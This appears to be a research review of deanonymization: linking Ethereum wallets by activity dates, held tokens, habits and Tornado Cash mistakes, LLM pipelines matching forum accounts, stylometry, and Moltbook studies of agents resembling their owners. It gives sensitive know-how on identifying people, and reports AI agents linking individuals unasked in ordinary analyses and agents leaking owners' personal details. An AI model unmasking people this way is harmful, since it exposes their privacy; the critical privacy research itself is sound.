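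| Facts known | Dates: accounts typically left | Dates: singled out | Tokens: accounts typically left | Tokens: singled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361,082 | 0% | 268,407 | 0% |
| 2 | 14,082 | 0% | 2,068 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 84 | 0% | 30 | 25.5% |
| 7 | 10 | 1.7% | 11 | 39.3% |
| 8 | 4 | 22.6% | 13 | 38.6% |
| 10 | 2 | 59.2% | 4 | 52.2% |

The first date provides 9.2 bits, the second adds 4.7, and the tenth adds 0.4. The gains shrink partly because people who are active on one day tend to be active on others, so the dates repeat some of the same information. There is also little left to learn by the last few dates.

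The token results are slightly worse with eight tokens than with seven. An extra true fact can never add candidates, so this could not happen if the test had followed the same accounts throughout. Each row must therefore come from a different sample, and differences of a point or two between rows mean little. Later rows also cover more active people. The last row of the date test includes only accounts that sent something on at least ten days in 2024, so the 59.2% does not apply to somebody who used Ethereum three times that year.

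Smirnov and colleagues present the token test as a model of what a known portfolio reveals, but they count tokens that the account has sent. People who post their portfolios name tokens that they hold. Someone who bought a token and never moved it would fail the test for that token, so strict matching would exclude the right account.

Learning ten dates about one person also takes effort. They could come from a leak or from years of posts, but a single wrong date rules out the target. Errors can arise because a trade just after midnight can have one date in the poster's time zone and another in the ledger's.

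### How often people post cues

To find out how common such disclosures are, Smirnov and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 posts from a public collection of cryptocurrency posts written on X (then Twitter) between January 2020 and April 2021. They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the posts, the list of cue types and some worked examples. The model found at least one cue in 2,381 posts (23.81%). It found 8,647 cues in those posts, an average of 3.63 each.

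Nearly half of the cues were tokens that somebody said they held or had moved. Addresses and exact balances, which can expose an account on their own, were much rarer. The collection includes only posts that mention a currency by its ticker symbol, such as $BTC or $ETH, and nobody had removed advertising, scams or posts by bots. Some of the cues would also be useless on Ethereum, such as a person saying that they own bitcoin, which is on a different blockchain.

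To check the model, Smirnov and colleagues had language models write 300 posts, half of them with cues, and reviewed the labels by hand. On these posts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 99% of the time about whether a post contained a cue, and it found the right types in 86% of the posts with cues. A smaller and faster Gemini model was nearly as good at detecting cues but identified the right types only 55% of the time.

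The results were much weaker on 300 real posts that people had labelled. In 88.3% of cases, the model agreed with the annotators on whether a post contained any cue. But it identified every type of cue they had listed in only 7 of the 23 posts where they had marked any. Smirnov and colleagues think this was mostly because annotators assumed that an Ethereum token meant the Ethereum blockchain, or that someone praising a token owned it, while the model required explicit evidence. A second look also showed that the annotators had missed some real cues.

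The 88.3% agreement is limited evidence that the model's labels are accurate. If the annotators found cues in only 23 of the 300 posts, a program that always answered "no cue" would have agreed with them 92.3% of the time. The annotators' share would then be about 8%, a third of the 23.81% that the model reported for the larger sample. The 23.81% is therefore not a firm estimate, though the human labels also contain errors and the true share may lie between the two.

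Smirnov and colleagues also never tried to connect the posts to Ethereum accounts. The study separately measures how identifying a true fact would be and counts how often people seem to state facts. A complete test would start with people whose wallets are known, extract cues from their real posts and check whether the search returned the right wallets. Without such a test, the paper provides no precision figure for social media posts.

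### Recognising a second wallet by its habits

*Blockchain is Watching You* does have known answers to check its results against. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) lets people register a readable name ending in ".eth" and attach it to an address. The researchers found 890 such names in Twitter profiles and looked up the addresses behind them. Of these names, 129 had exactly two addresses, and each pair presumably belonged to the same person.

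They mixed these with addresses from a registry of human Ethereum users and from users of Tornado Cash, a mixer. After removing addresses that had sent fewer than five transactions, they had 3,321 left. They then took one address of a pair, ranked all the others by similarity to it, and checked how high its partner ranked. They compared the addresses on three signals.

The first was the time of day. People sleep, and they live in different time zones, so the hours at which an address sends transactions form a profile. The researchers described each address by the mean, median and spread of its transaction times and by the share in each part of the day. Dividing the day into blocks of four to six hours worked best.

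The second was the gas price, the fee the sender offers per unit of computation. The researchers divided each price by that day's network average so that high prices on a busy day would not be mistaken for a sender's preference. Most people accept one of the slow, average or fast settings their wallet software suggests. In 2020 the price was a single number, but Ethereum has since changed its fee system, so this result may not carry over to the newer fee fields.

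The third was the address's position in the network of payments. Somebody with two wallets may use the same exchange or game from both, or move money between them. The researchers drew a graph with addresses as points and payments as lines. They then used node embedding methods to give each address a list of 128 numbers, chosen so that similar addresses got similar lists. The two best methods were Diff2Vec, which treats addresses as similar if they have the same neighbours, and Role2Vec, which treats them as similar if they play a similar part in the network. The best results came from combining the two methods' rankings with a harmonic average, which strongly favours an address near the top of either ranking.

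The table gives approximate results for each signal. The average place is converted from AUC, which is the chance that the true partner ranks above a randomly chosen other address.

| Signal | Gain (bits) | Average place of the partner | Partner in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 1,660 | 3% |
| Gas price | 0.1 | 1,330 | 10% |
| Time of day | 0.4 | 1,030 | 20% |
| Payment graph, combined | 1.6 | 500 | 60% |

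Gas prices are barely better than chance. Time of day does somewhat better, but it mostly separates people in distant time zones and cannot distinguish two strangers who keep the same hours. The payment graph is by far the best signal. *Mining social and cryptocurrency networks* (Béres, 2022), a summary of the first author's doctoral thesis, ranks the three signals in the same order.

An average gain of 1.6 bits only cuts the number of candidates to about a third, yet the combined method ranked the true partner first for about a fifth of the pairs, compared with about one in 3,300 for random guessing. As with exact quantities, the average combines people whose wallets are easy to connect with people whose wallets are not. The 1.6 bits are not directly comparable with the 13.9 bits for the hour of a transaction, because there the investigator already has a true statement about the target,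 whereas here the investigator has only habits.

The people in this test had linked both addresses to one public name, so they were not trying to hide the connection. Some had probably sent money directly from one address to the other, which would make the pair easy to find in the payment graph. The researchers describe removing such direct payments in a later test on mixer users, but not in this one. A second wallet that its owner wanted to hide would presumably be harder to link. The pool was also small, and a method that ranks the right address first among 3,321 could easily rank it much lower among 216 million.

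The method also only links one address to another. This leads to a person when one of the two is already publicly tied to them, for example through an ENS name in a Twitter profile. The researchers found that some publicly named addresses had been used for gambling and adult services.

At least 129 of the 890 names, about one in seven, led to more than one address, counting only the addresses that people chose to make public. The assumption that each user has one address, which Smirnov and colleagues rely on, therefore fails fairly often even for people.

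### What mixers hide

Smirnov and colleagues recommend privacy tools as the most robust defence and write that mixers such as Tornado Cash make linkage attacks impossible. *Blockchain is Watching You* gives reasons to doubt this. In Tornado Cash, many people pay the same fixed sum into a smart contract, and each later withdraws it to a new address with a cryptographic proof that shows they made one of the deposits but not which one.

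The mathematics is sound, but users made mistakes that linked their withdrawals to their deposits. Some withdrew to the address they had deposited from. Others set an unusual gas price by hand and used it for both transactions, or later sent money directly between the deposit and withdrawal addresses. These three mistakes were enough to link 218 of 1,272 withdrawals (17.1%) from the pool for deposits of 0.1 ether. The share was lower for the 100-ether pool, at 7 of 132 (5.3%), perhaps because people moving larger sums took more care.

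Most of the linked users withdrew their money within a day, which made them easier to trace. If an investigator assumes that everyone does this, the average number of candidate deposits in the 0.1-ether pool falls from 400 to about 12, and comparing users' habits narrows it further. But this assumption rules out the true deposit of anyone who waited longer. The researchers could also check their rankings only on people already linked by a repeated gas price or a direct payment. Their results therefore describe careless users, and the other 83% of withdrawals from that pool may have been much harder to trace.

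### The accounts left out

Both papers aim to study people. To exclude bots and exchanges from the test of activity dates, Smirnov and colleagues dropped every account with more than 250 transactions in 2024. That limit is about two transactions every three days, so a program that bought one price feed each morning would have exceeded it by early September.

The result depends heavily on this exclusion. An account that sends something every day fits any list of dates, so it can never be ruled out. If the pool had contained just 100 such accounts, no list of dates could have left fewer than 100 candidates, and the share of people singled out would have been zero instead of 59.2%. Smirnov and colleagues say that without the filter, adding more cues of the same type makes the search converge on the busiest accounts, which they call noise. For an investigator looking for an automated account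 that is active every day, even a hundred dates would not separate the target from the other accounts like it.

The description of the token test mentions no such filter. Exchange wallets and trading bots send many different tokens, so they may be among the accounts that ten tokens singled out. If so, the 52.2% partly measures how distinctive very busy accounts are and is less reliable as a figure for ordinary people.

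*Blockchain is Watching You* excluded automated accounts earlier, when collecting addresses. It used Twitter profiles and a registry of humans to find addresses that presumably belonged to regular users and not to trading or exchange bots. It then removed 938 of the 4,259 addresses collected because they had sent fewer than five transactions. An operator who gives an agent a new wallet for each job would create many addresses below this minimum, while an agent that keeps one wallet and pays for something every day would exceed the limit in the date test. Neither paper reports separate results for automated accounts, so there is no measured error rate for either kind of agent wallet.

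## Experiments: linking accounts by what their users write

Matching a wallet to someone's posts about trades may reveal only another pseudonym, the name on a social media account. An investigator can then try to identify the person by comparing what the account's user writes with what known people have written elsewhere. Agents post too, so the same comparison might connect an agent's account to its operator. The methods go back to an attack on film ratings that used no prose.

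### Rare films and the Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered a million dollars for a better way to predict ratings. It had removed the subscribers' names but kept the date of each rating. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much an outsider would need to know about a subscriber's viewing to find their record.

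Their program scores each record by how closely its stars and dates match the ratings the outsider knows. A film with n ratings has a weight of 1/log n, so obscure films count for more. A film that 100 subscribers rated gets 2.5 times the weight of one that 100,000 rated, though the gap is wider in bits of information, 12.2 against 2.3. The program names the highest-scoring record if its score exceeds the runner-up's by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores, and otherwise gives no answer.

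The method could single out 99% of records from eight known ratings, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates correct to within three days were enough for 68%. Netflix had released only about an eighth of its customers' records, so Narayanan and Shmatikov also deleted the target's record and searched again. The method usually reported correctly that the target was missing.

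In these trials the "known" ratings came from the target's own record. In a more realistic test, Narayanan and Shmatikov took a few dozen users of IMDb, a public film site, and found strong matches for two of them. These were 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the runners-up, but the researchers could not confirm either match. The method works because most people have seen a few obscure films, and hardly any two people have seen several of the same ones. A wallet's collection of minor tokens can identify its user for the same reason.

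### Four stages for reading prose

The Netflix attack needs data in columns, but most of what people reveal about themselves online is in sentences. Lermen and colleagues use the same logic but have language models read the text. In their main test, they started from 987 profiles on LinkedIn, the professional networking site, and looked for the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum. They could check the matches because these users had put their LinkedIn address in their forum biography. Before the search, a model deleted names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts.

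The method has four stages:

- **Extract.** A language model condenses each account's comments into a short biography covering such things as jobs, places and interests.
- **Search.** Another model turns each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. A program retrieves the 100 accounts closest to the target.
- **Reason.** A cheap model reads the shortlist and picks one account or none. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then checks that pick against the profile.
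- **Calibrate.** The stronger model states its confidence, and the investigator throws out every match below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold gives better precision and lower recall.

For comparison, Lermen and colleagues adapted the Netflix attack to 332 attributes such as programming languages, employers and cities.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
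|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The older method ranked the right account first for 5.1% of targets, but its scores gave almost no indication of which answers to trust. Much of the gain from using language models comes from abstaining when a match is unreliable.

At the strictest setting, the full method found about 445 accounts and made four or five mistakes. The 45.1% figure is less stable than it looks because the threshold depends on so few mistakes. In a separate analysis of pool size, Lermen and colleagues got 33.0% with the same number of candidates at the same precision. The figures in the 90% column barely differ between the two analyses.

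Lermen and colleagues also tested the case where an investigator has no prepared pool of candidates. They gave an AI agent with web search the summarised and stripped profiles of 338 Hacker News users and asked it who they were. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, which is 67% recall at 90% precision, and each attempt cost between $1 and $4. It did worse on Reddit, where it identified 13 of 25 academics and misnamed 5. Of 36 people who had asked for career advice, it identified 9 and misnamed 1, probably because many wrote about software jobs in general terms and never mentioned an employer or a project.

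### How much overlap a match needs

A test on film discussions is closer to the original Netflix setting. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in 2024 in both the main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each user's posts in the main forum as one account and those in the smaller forums as another, and reduced each account to a list of films with estimated ratings and dates.

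At 90% precision, the method linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film on both sides. Recall rose to 8.4% with two to four shared films, 23.2% with five to nine, and 48.1% with ten or more. Overall recall was only 8.5% because almost half the sample shared a single film and just 241 people shared ten or more. These rates are far below the Netflix results for a similar number of films. In the Netflix work, the outsider knew the star ratings and their approximate dates, whereas here a model had to guess ratings from remarks that might be spread over months.

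### Larger pools and missing people

Real searches involve more candidates than these tests did. In the Hacker News test, recall at 90% precision fell from 90.0% with 10 candidates to 68.3% with 1,000 and 55.2% with 89,000. A line fitted to all six pool sizes drops about nine percentage points for every tenfold increase in candidates, and extending it gives about 45% for a million.

Lermen and colleagues made a similar projection from a third dataset. They split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users in two, discarded a year of comments around the split, and tried to match the earlier halves to the later ones in a pool of 10,000. Here they calibrated with a tournament in which a model repeatedly compared two proposed matches and judged which was more plausible. The method linked about a third of users at 99% precision. Its projected recall at 90% precision is about 35% for a pool of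 a million candidates. The projection extends a straight line through only three pool sizes, the largest a hundredth of the target size, and Lermen and colleagues say it has "large margins of error". In Rocher and colleagues' model of identification, accuracy can fall at an increasing rate as the pool grows, so a straight line may well be too optimistic.

These figures also assume that every target has an account in the pool. To test cases where this is false, Lermen and colleagues ran a version without the tournament on about 5,000 additional users who had no match, and recalculated precision for lower base rates. They report that recall at 90% precision stays at 9% or more even if only one target in 10,000 has a match.

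The sample is too small to support that claim. At such a base rate, a method with 9% recall and 90% precision can give a false name for only about one in a million targets who have no match. Even if it gave no false names for 5,000 targets, the usual 95% bound would allow a true rate of up to 3 in 5,000, at which precision would be about 1.5%. The method may be as good as Lermen and colleagues suggest, but showing this would take millions of unmatched targets.

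### Weak cues in searches and chats

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose AI agents link people without a specially designed pipeline. They began by repeating the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 subscribers. For each target, they gave the agent instructions in ordinary language and two to eight ratings, with deliberate errors of up to one star in the score and three weeks in the date.

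With eight ratings, every method worked. GPT-5 found 99.0% of targets, and the 2008 method found about as many. With two ratings, GPT-5 found 79.2%, while the 2008 method found 56.0% or 60.2%, depending on how much date error it allowed. Claude 4.5 found 53.3%, and its results varied widely between samples, often because it left several candidates unresolved. These percentages are not directly comparable with the original ones, because a pool of 1,000 is nearly 500 times smaller than the one Netflix released.

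Ko and colleagues then used search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They excluded histories in which people had searched for their own names or pasted in a CV, and chose 40 of the rest that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests. An agent with web access inferred a rough profile from each history and searched for someone who matched it. Ko and colleagues could corroborate 10 of the identities it proposed. They chose the 40 histories because they looked promising, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method works on ordinary search histories.

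Conversations with AI systems contain similar cues. From redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI, the agent reached six identities that Ko and colleagues could corroborate, mostly by matching descriptions of methods to published papers. Lermen and colleagues' agent made nine identifications from the same collection that they judged correct by hand, and two more that looked wrong. Ko and colleagues' agent also reached one identity from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations. Those logs came from a group of at most 12 possible users, and the person it named was in that group. An operator's instructions to an agent are a similar record, although normally only the operator and some service companies can read them.

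To find out when agents make such links, Ko and colleagues built a benchmark called InferLink. Each case has two tables of ten people, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five attributes, two of them rare enough to identify that person. The data stay the same while the request changes. In one version, the user asks for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In another, the user asks the agent to find anyone who is in both tables, and in a third, to find a particular customer.

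Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of the ordinary analyses, where the user had not asked for a match, and GPT-5 did so in 13%. When the user asked for a match without naming a target, the figures rose to 92% and 85%. A privacy instruction in the system prompt cut the rates to 7% or less for both models, but it also reduced Claude 4.5's completion of legitimate tasks with a named target from 99% to 45%. Because InferLink uses only ten records on each side, it measures whether a model will link people much more than how well it can find them among many records.

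### Who was in the tests

All 987 people in the Hacker News test had publicly connected their two accounts. Someone who wants to keep a forum account secret would presumably say less about an employer or a home town, and removing names from the data afterwards does not correct for that difference. The two Reddit tests avoid this problem, but each pair of accounts was made by splitting one account in two, whereas a person with a secret second account might keep certain subjects off it. The film test also left out anyone whose two halves had no film in common.

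Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures are probably too high for these reasons. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to the wider internet, since a method that abstains when uncertain should not guess wrongly more often about ordinary people. This argument is reasonable for people but weaker for agents, because thousands of agents may run on one model with similar prompts, and their accounts could resemble each other far more than human accounts do.

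The split-history test cannot show whether the method works on AI agents, because its sample deliberately excluded automated accounts. Lermen and colleagues dropped anyone who averaged more than 24 comments a day, any username ending in "bot" or "gpt", and other bots on a hand-compiled list. They also required three years of activity and at least 200 comments, which would rule out any recently launched agent. The wallet studies on Ethereum have the same gap.

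In the split-history test, the instructions for the extraction stage were to record lasting personal facts, such as a city or a profession, and to skip a sarcastic or informal tone as too common to be useful. So the method links people mainly by what they say about their lives. An agent has no home town or career, so there would be little to extract unless its operator's details slipped into its posts.

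### When a model rewrites the text

If an agent's posts contain no biographical details, an investigator might still try to recognise the operator's writing style. Style is a weak guide to an unknown author even when a human wrote the text. Comparing styles can only help once the right person is on a list of candidates. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a GPT-4.1 agent tried to identify who wrote each of 1,000 news articles. Using web search and its own knowledge, the agent included the true author in its list of 20 candidates for only 1.2% of the articles. With a prepared database of journalists and their earlier work, this rose to 78.1%.

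Language models weaken an author's style when they rewrite a text. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained two programs on people's original writing to identify who wrote a text. They then tested the programs on new messages, before and after an AI assistant had rewritten these "for clarity and professionalism". One program, LUAR, is a neural network trained to recognise authors. The other counts words and short strings of characters. Every message came from one of the known authors (50 for blogs, 20 for email and 25 for news).

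| Text | Random guess | LUAR, original | LUAR, rewritten | Word counts, original | Word counts, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 2% | 81.5% | 15.0% | 81.0% | 42.5% |
| Work email | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% | 93.8% | 65.1% |
| News | 4% | 71.0% | 70.0% | 91.0% | 81.0% |

Rewriting hardly changed the news results because each journalist covered a fixed subject, which a rewrite keeps. Much of the signal that word counts pick up in blogs and email may also come from subject matter, and some of the email signal came from people's signatures. Correcting only grammar and spelling hurt the linking much less. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that personal narratives similarly became more uniform in style when three different models rewrote them.

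Neither asking the assistant to preserve the author's voice nor collecting more messages made authors much easier to identify. In a smaller test with 20 bloggers, LUAR identified everyone from eight original messages each, but with rewritten messages its accuracy levelled off at about 50%, ten times better than guessing. This suggests that a thousand posts from an agent may not reveal much more about its operator's style than a few dozen. But Malik and Awan compared rewritten messages with unaltered samples. An investigator might do better by first running the known samples through the same assistant, which they did not test.

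### The model's style and the person's

In those experiments a human wrote the first draft, but an agent usually composes its posts from a prompt. The closest experiments to this ask a model to write something new in a given person's style. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, showed six models three product reviews by each of 100 Amazon customers and had the models write more reviews as that customer. They counted an imitation as successful if LUAR placed it as close to the customer's reviews as two texts by one person typically are to each other.

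Five of the six models succeeded 0% to 2.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reached 32.5%, mostly by copying. Its reviews under the simple prompt contained 743 sentences copied word for word from the samples, while customers repeated their own sentences 58 times. Gupta and Ishihara also picked customers with unusually consistent styles, which made imitation easier.

These models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which more elaborate attacks with open models fooled authorship tests in up to 78% of impersonation attempts. They also report that *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found imitation harder in blogs and forums than in news and email. A determined operator could perhaps give an agent somebody else's style, and a style match would then point to an innocent person.

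The models were much easier to recognise than the people they were imitating. A classifier deciding whether a review came from a human or from one of the six models was right about 87% of the time. Identifying the model is of limited use for finding an operator, because even a perfect choice among six equally common models provides only log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and leaves everyone who uses that model as a candidate. A model's writing style can also be faked. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, trained a small model whose rewrites made classifiers attribute a text to a chosen wrong model 61% of the time. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that such attributions shift with the prompt and the generation settings, and recommends treating them as probabilistic evidence.

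Some traces of the person do remain, though, and *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) measured where they appear. Sawant had a model write posts in the style of 50 bloggers and scored pairs of texts with LUAR, where a higher score means the texts are more alike. Real posts by the same blogger averaged 0.756, and posts by two different bloggers averaged 0.626. Posts the model wrote in a blogger's style scored only about 0.50 against that blogger's real posts, lower than the average for two different bloggers.

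LUAR matched generated posts to each other more reliably than to the bloggers they were written for. Two sets of generated posts scored 0.932 when written for the same blogger and 0.858 when written for different bloggers. LUAR ranked a same-blogger pair above a different-blogger pair 92% of the time, but picked a generated post's real target over another blogger 63% of the time. Each blogger's prompts came from that person's own posts, so shared subjects may account for part of the 92%. If the pattern holds for agents, text could be better evidence that two agents have the same instructions than of who wrote those instructions.

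## Field studies: how far agents resemble their known owners

In the style experiments, researchers chose the people and wrote the prompts. Testing whether ordinary agents reveal who operates them requires many working agents whose operators are already known. Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026, has such agents. In principle only AI agents may post there, and most of those that do are publicly linked to someone's X account.

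### Moltbook and its record of owners

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers and connect to a language model. The agent may also read its user's files and help with their work, so it can know a lot about them before it posts anything. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent registers with a single request, and a person then claims it by confirming an email address and publishing a post on X. A scheduler called the heartbeat then wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, which may lead to a new post.

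Moltbook calls the person who claims an agent its "owner", and this person will normally be the operator. The claim gives researchers a known answer to check their guesses against, but it leads only to an X account. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that 30.9% of 18,651 owner accounts had no followers and 6.7% had handles typical of automatically created accounts. Many of these may be throwaway accounts that don't identify anyone.

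On 31 January the security company Wiz reported to Moltbook that anyone on the internet could read and change its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* says the database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. Fortune (2026) quoted Wiz's Gal Nagli as saying that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio is weak support for that, because it counts registered agents, and anyone could register millions of them with a simple loop. Only 20,894 agents had posted by 2 February, not many more than there were owners. Some owners did run groups of active agents. Li found that 31% of early agents shared a base name with at least two others, and the largest group had 167 members.

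The security flaw also makes the record of owners less reliable, because anyone who found it could have posted as any agent. Even without the flaw, a person could write a post by hand and send it under an agent's name, and Moltbook could not check this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes the result as impersonation at scale and ambiguous identities.

### Comparing agents with their owners

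*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the public links to measure behavioural transfer, the resemblance between an agent's output and its operator's behaviour. The researchers collected the agents' posts on 2 February and up to ten recent tweets from each owner five days later. Of the 17,745 posting agents with a linked account, they could compare 10,659 with their owners. They excluded the other 40%, almost all because the owner had tweeted nothing or only the standard claiming message. No method of comparing texts would work for those agents.

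Luo and colleagues measured the same 43 features in each owner's tweets and each agent's posts. Six cover topics, such as how often cryptocurrency words appear. Seven cover moral and political values, 12 cover emotional tone, and 18 cover style, such as the share of capital letters. For each feature, they ranked the owners and the agents separately and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

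Of the 43 correlations, 37 were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, but the correlations were very small. The median across all 43 was 0.067 and the maximum was 0.174. In a sample this large, even a correlation of 0.02 can be significant, so significance here means only that the true value is probably not zero.

| Feature | All pairs | Owners with ten tweets |
|---|---|---|
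| Share of capital letters | 0.174 | 0.193 |
| Cryptocurrency words | 0.166 | 0.219 |
| Negative sentiment | 0.153 | 0.161 |
| Words about AI | 0.101 | 0.170 |
| Average word length | 0.095 | 0.154 |
| Words expressing joy | 0.001 | 0.030 |

The second column covers the 2,258 pairs in which the owner had ten usable tweets. Its higher figures suggest that very short samples understate the resemblance, although owners who tweet more may also differ in other ways.

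For comparison, Luo and colleagues write that one person's style on two platforms correlates at roughly 0.10 to 0.15, but the source they cite does not support this figure. If correct, it would make the typical agent about half as similar to its owner as the owner is to themselves. The cited paper, *Chameleons in imagined conversations* by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), measures whether characters in film scripts pick up small words, such as articles and pronouns, from the line they are replying to. It contains no estimate for one person on two platforms.

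Luo and colleagues also compared each owner's tweets with their agent's posts as a whole, by turning both into embeddings and measuring their similarity. The average similarity was 0.288 for true pairs and 0.205 for random ones. When they reshuffled the pairs 10,000 times, no reshuffled average reached the true one, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But the difference between the averages is of little use for judging any single agent, because the true pairs had a standard deviation of 0.171, about twice that difference. If random pairs vary as much and both distributions are roughly normal, an agent's true owner would score higher than a randomly chosen owner only about 63% of the time. In a search of all 10,659 owners, the true owner would rank about 3,900th on average.

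Luo and colleagues argue in their introduction that agents cannot have influenced their owners' tweets, because the tweets came first. Their description of the data contradicts this, since they took each person's most recent tweets without checking whether the tweets were older than the agent. Some owners were probably tweeting about their agents that week, and a few may have had the agent write the tweets. This matters more for a claim about cause and effect than for linkage, because a resemblance can connect two accounts whichever one influenced the other.

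### Instructions or accumulated habits

An agent might resemble its operator because the operator wrote its instructions, or because it picked up the operator's habits from conversations and files. An operator who wants to stay hidden can rewrite the instructions, but may not notice that the agent has copied their habits.

Luo and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the bio from that of everyday interaction by looking at the roughly 5,300 agents with no public bio. In this group, 33 of the 37 correlations were still significant, and the median across all 43 features was 0.074, slightly higher than in the full sample. They concluded that the bio was unlikely to be the main source of the resemblance and that everyday interaction best fit the evidence.

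The test cannot rule out deliberate instructions, because each agent generates its own bio during registration, drawing on private configuration files that the researchers could not see. An agent with an empty bio may still have detailed instructions. Bios also seem to have little effect on what agents post. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their bio. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents over a month, found that agents kept only loosely to their declared personas, and more loosely the more they interacted. If agents' resemblance to their owners also fades with interaction, Luo and colleagues' first-week data may show it near its peak.

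Luo and colleagues had a second argument for everyday interaction. Pairs that matched well on one group of features, such as emotional tone, tended to match on the others too, with an average correlation of 0.092. The researchers thought this unlikely if owners had set each trait separately, but acknowledged that one comprehensive set of instructions could produce the same pattern.

A shared language could also produce the resemblance. For most features, their program deleted all characters outside the basic English set before counting words. If an owner and an agent both write in Chinese, nearly all their word counts drop to zero, and the two appear to match on topics, values and style. The checks they describe cover the amount of text, its timing and its topics, but not its language. If language explains much of the resemblance, an investigator would learn only that the owner is one of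 many people who write in Chinese.

### What the correlations are worth in bits

The correlations can be converted into bits, the measure used earlier for cues about wallets. This calculation is an illustration and does not come from Luo and colleagues. Suppose that a feature is normally distributed among both owners and agents, with correlation ρ between them. Knowing the agent's value then provides, on average,

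I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

bits of information about the owner's. For the median correlation of 0.067, this is about 0.003 bits. If all 43 features had that correlation and were independent of one another, they would provide 0.14 bits together. Picking one owner out of 10,659 takes log₂ 10,659, or about 13.4 bits.

The features therefore supply about 1% of the information needed, reducing the effective number of candidates from 10,659 to about 9,700. Using each feature's own correlation instead of the median raises the total to only 0.21 bits. To reach the 13.4 bits needed, each of the 43 features would need a correlation of about 0.59.

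Errors in the assumptions behind this estimate push it both up and down. The features overlap (for example, the positive, negative and neutral shares of a text add up to one), which lowers the true total. But keyword counts are far from normally distributed, and an unusual word that an owner and an agent both use often would be much better evidence than the average suggests, as a rare film would be.

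Noisy data probably make the estimate too low. Half of the agents had written at most two posts, and no owner contributed more than ten tweets. If only 30% of the variation in each measurement reflected lasting habits, a measured correlation of 0.067 would correspond to a true one of about 0.22. With enough text to measure those habits accurately, the 43 features would provide about 1.6 bits, which is more than ten times the first estimate but still far too little to identify anyone.

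Better models could help more than longer samples. Even if every feature had a correlation of 0.15, the highest value Luo and colleagues give for one person on two platforms, the features would provide only 0.7 bits. Yet the language models used by Lermen and colleagues linked about half of their human targets in a much larger pool, so word counts evidently miss most of the identifying information in a text. Luo and colleagues did not have a language model read each agent's posts and search for the owner, so the posts may reveal more than the 0.14 bits these 43 features provide.

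### What agents reveal about their owners

A single fact can reveal more about an agent's owner than all 43 style features combined. If one owner in 100 lives in a certain city, an agent's mention of that city provides 6.6 bits, nearly 50 times as much as the features. Mentioning a job that one owner in 50 has would add 5.6 bits. If the two facts are independent, only about two of the 10,659 owners would fit both.

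Luo and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku, read all 44,588 posts and flag personal information about the owner, excluding anything the agent's public bio already revealed. They found such information in at least one post from 34.6% of the agents. The most common topic was the owner's work (27.3% of agents), followed by location (12.1%), relationships (6.1%), daily routines (4.6%), money (4.0%) and health (1.0%).

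To check the model, two of the researchers read a sample of the posts. They rejected 45 (12%) of the model's 376 high-confidence flags and found disclosures in 6 of the 361 posts it had not flagged. The published figures exclude all medium-confidence flags, although 59% of those in the sample were correct. The share of posts with disclosures is therefore probably somewhat higher than the 14% reported.

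The 34.6% includes agents whose disclosures are too general to identify their owners. For example, a post saying that the agent helps its human with Android development counts as a disclosure about work, but it fits a great many OpenClaw users. By contrast, one agent named its owner's app when describing a daily report that included the app's App Store ranking. That could be enough to find the owner without other evidence. The names of 6.8% of the agents referred directly to the owner's X handle.

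The researchers also could not check whether most of the statements were true, and a language model can invent details about its owner. *Got a Secret?* (2026) avoids this problem by simulating a network of 2,533 agents modelled on real Moltbook introductions. Each agent gets a made-up private profile, so that study's researchers know which facts it could leak and can tell a leak from a remark on the same subject.

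Luo and colleagues believe that many of the disclosures were unintended, partly because 47.4% of the posts containing them were negative or mocking. Tone is weak evidence of intention, since a post about somebody's debts will sound negative even if that person asked the agent to write it. In one of the paper's three most striking cases, the agent revealed its owner's illness and unemployment while also asking for money.

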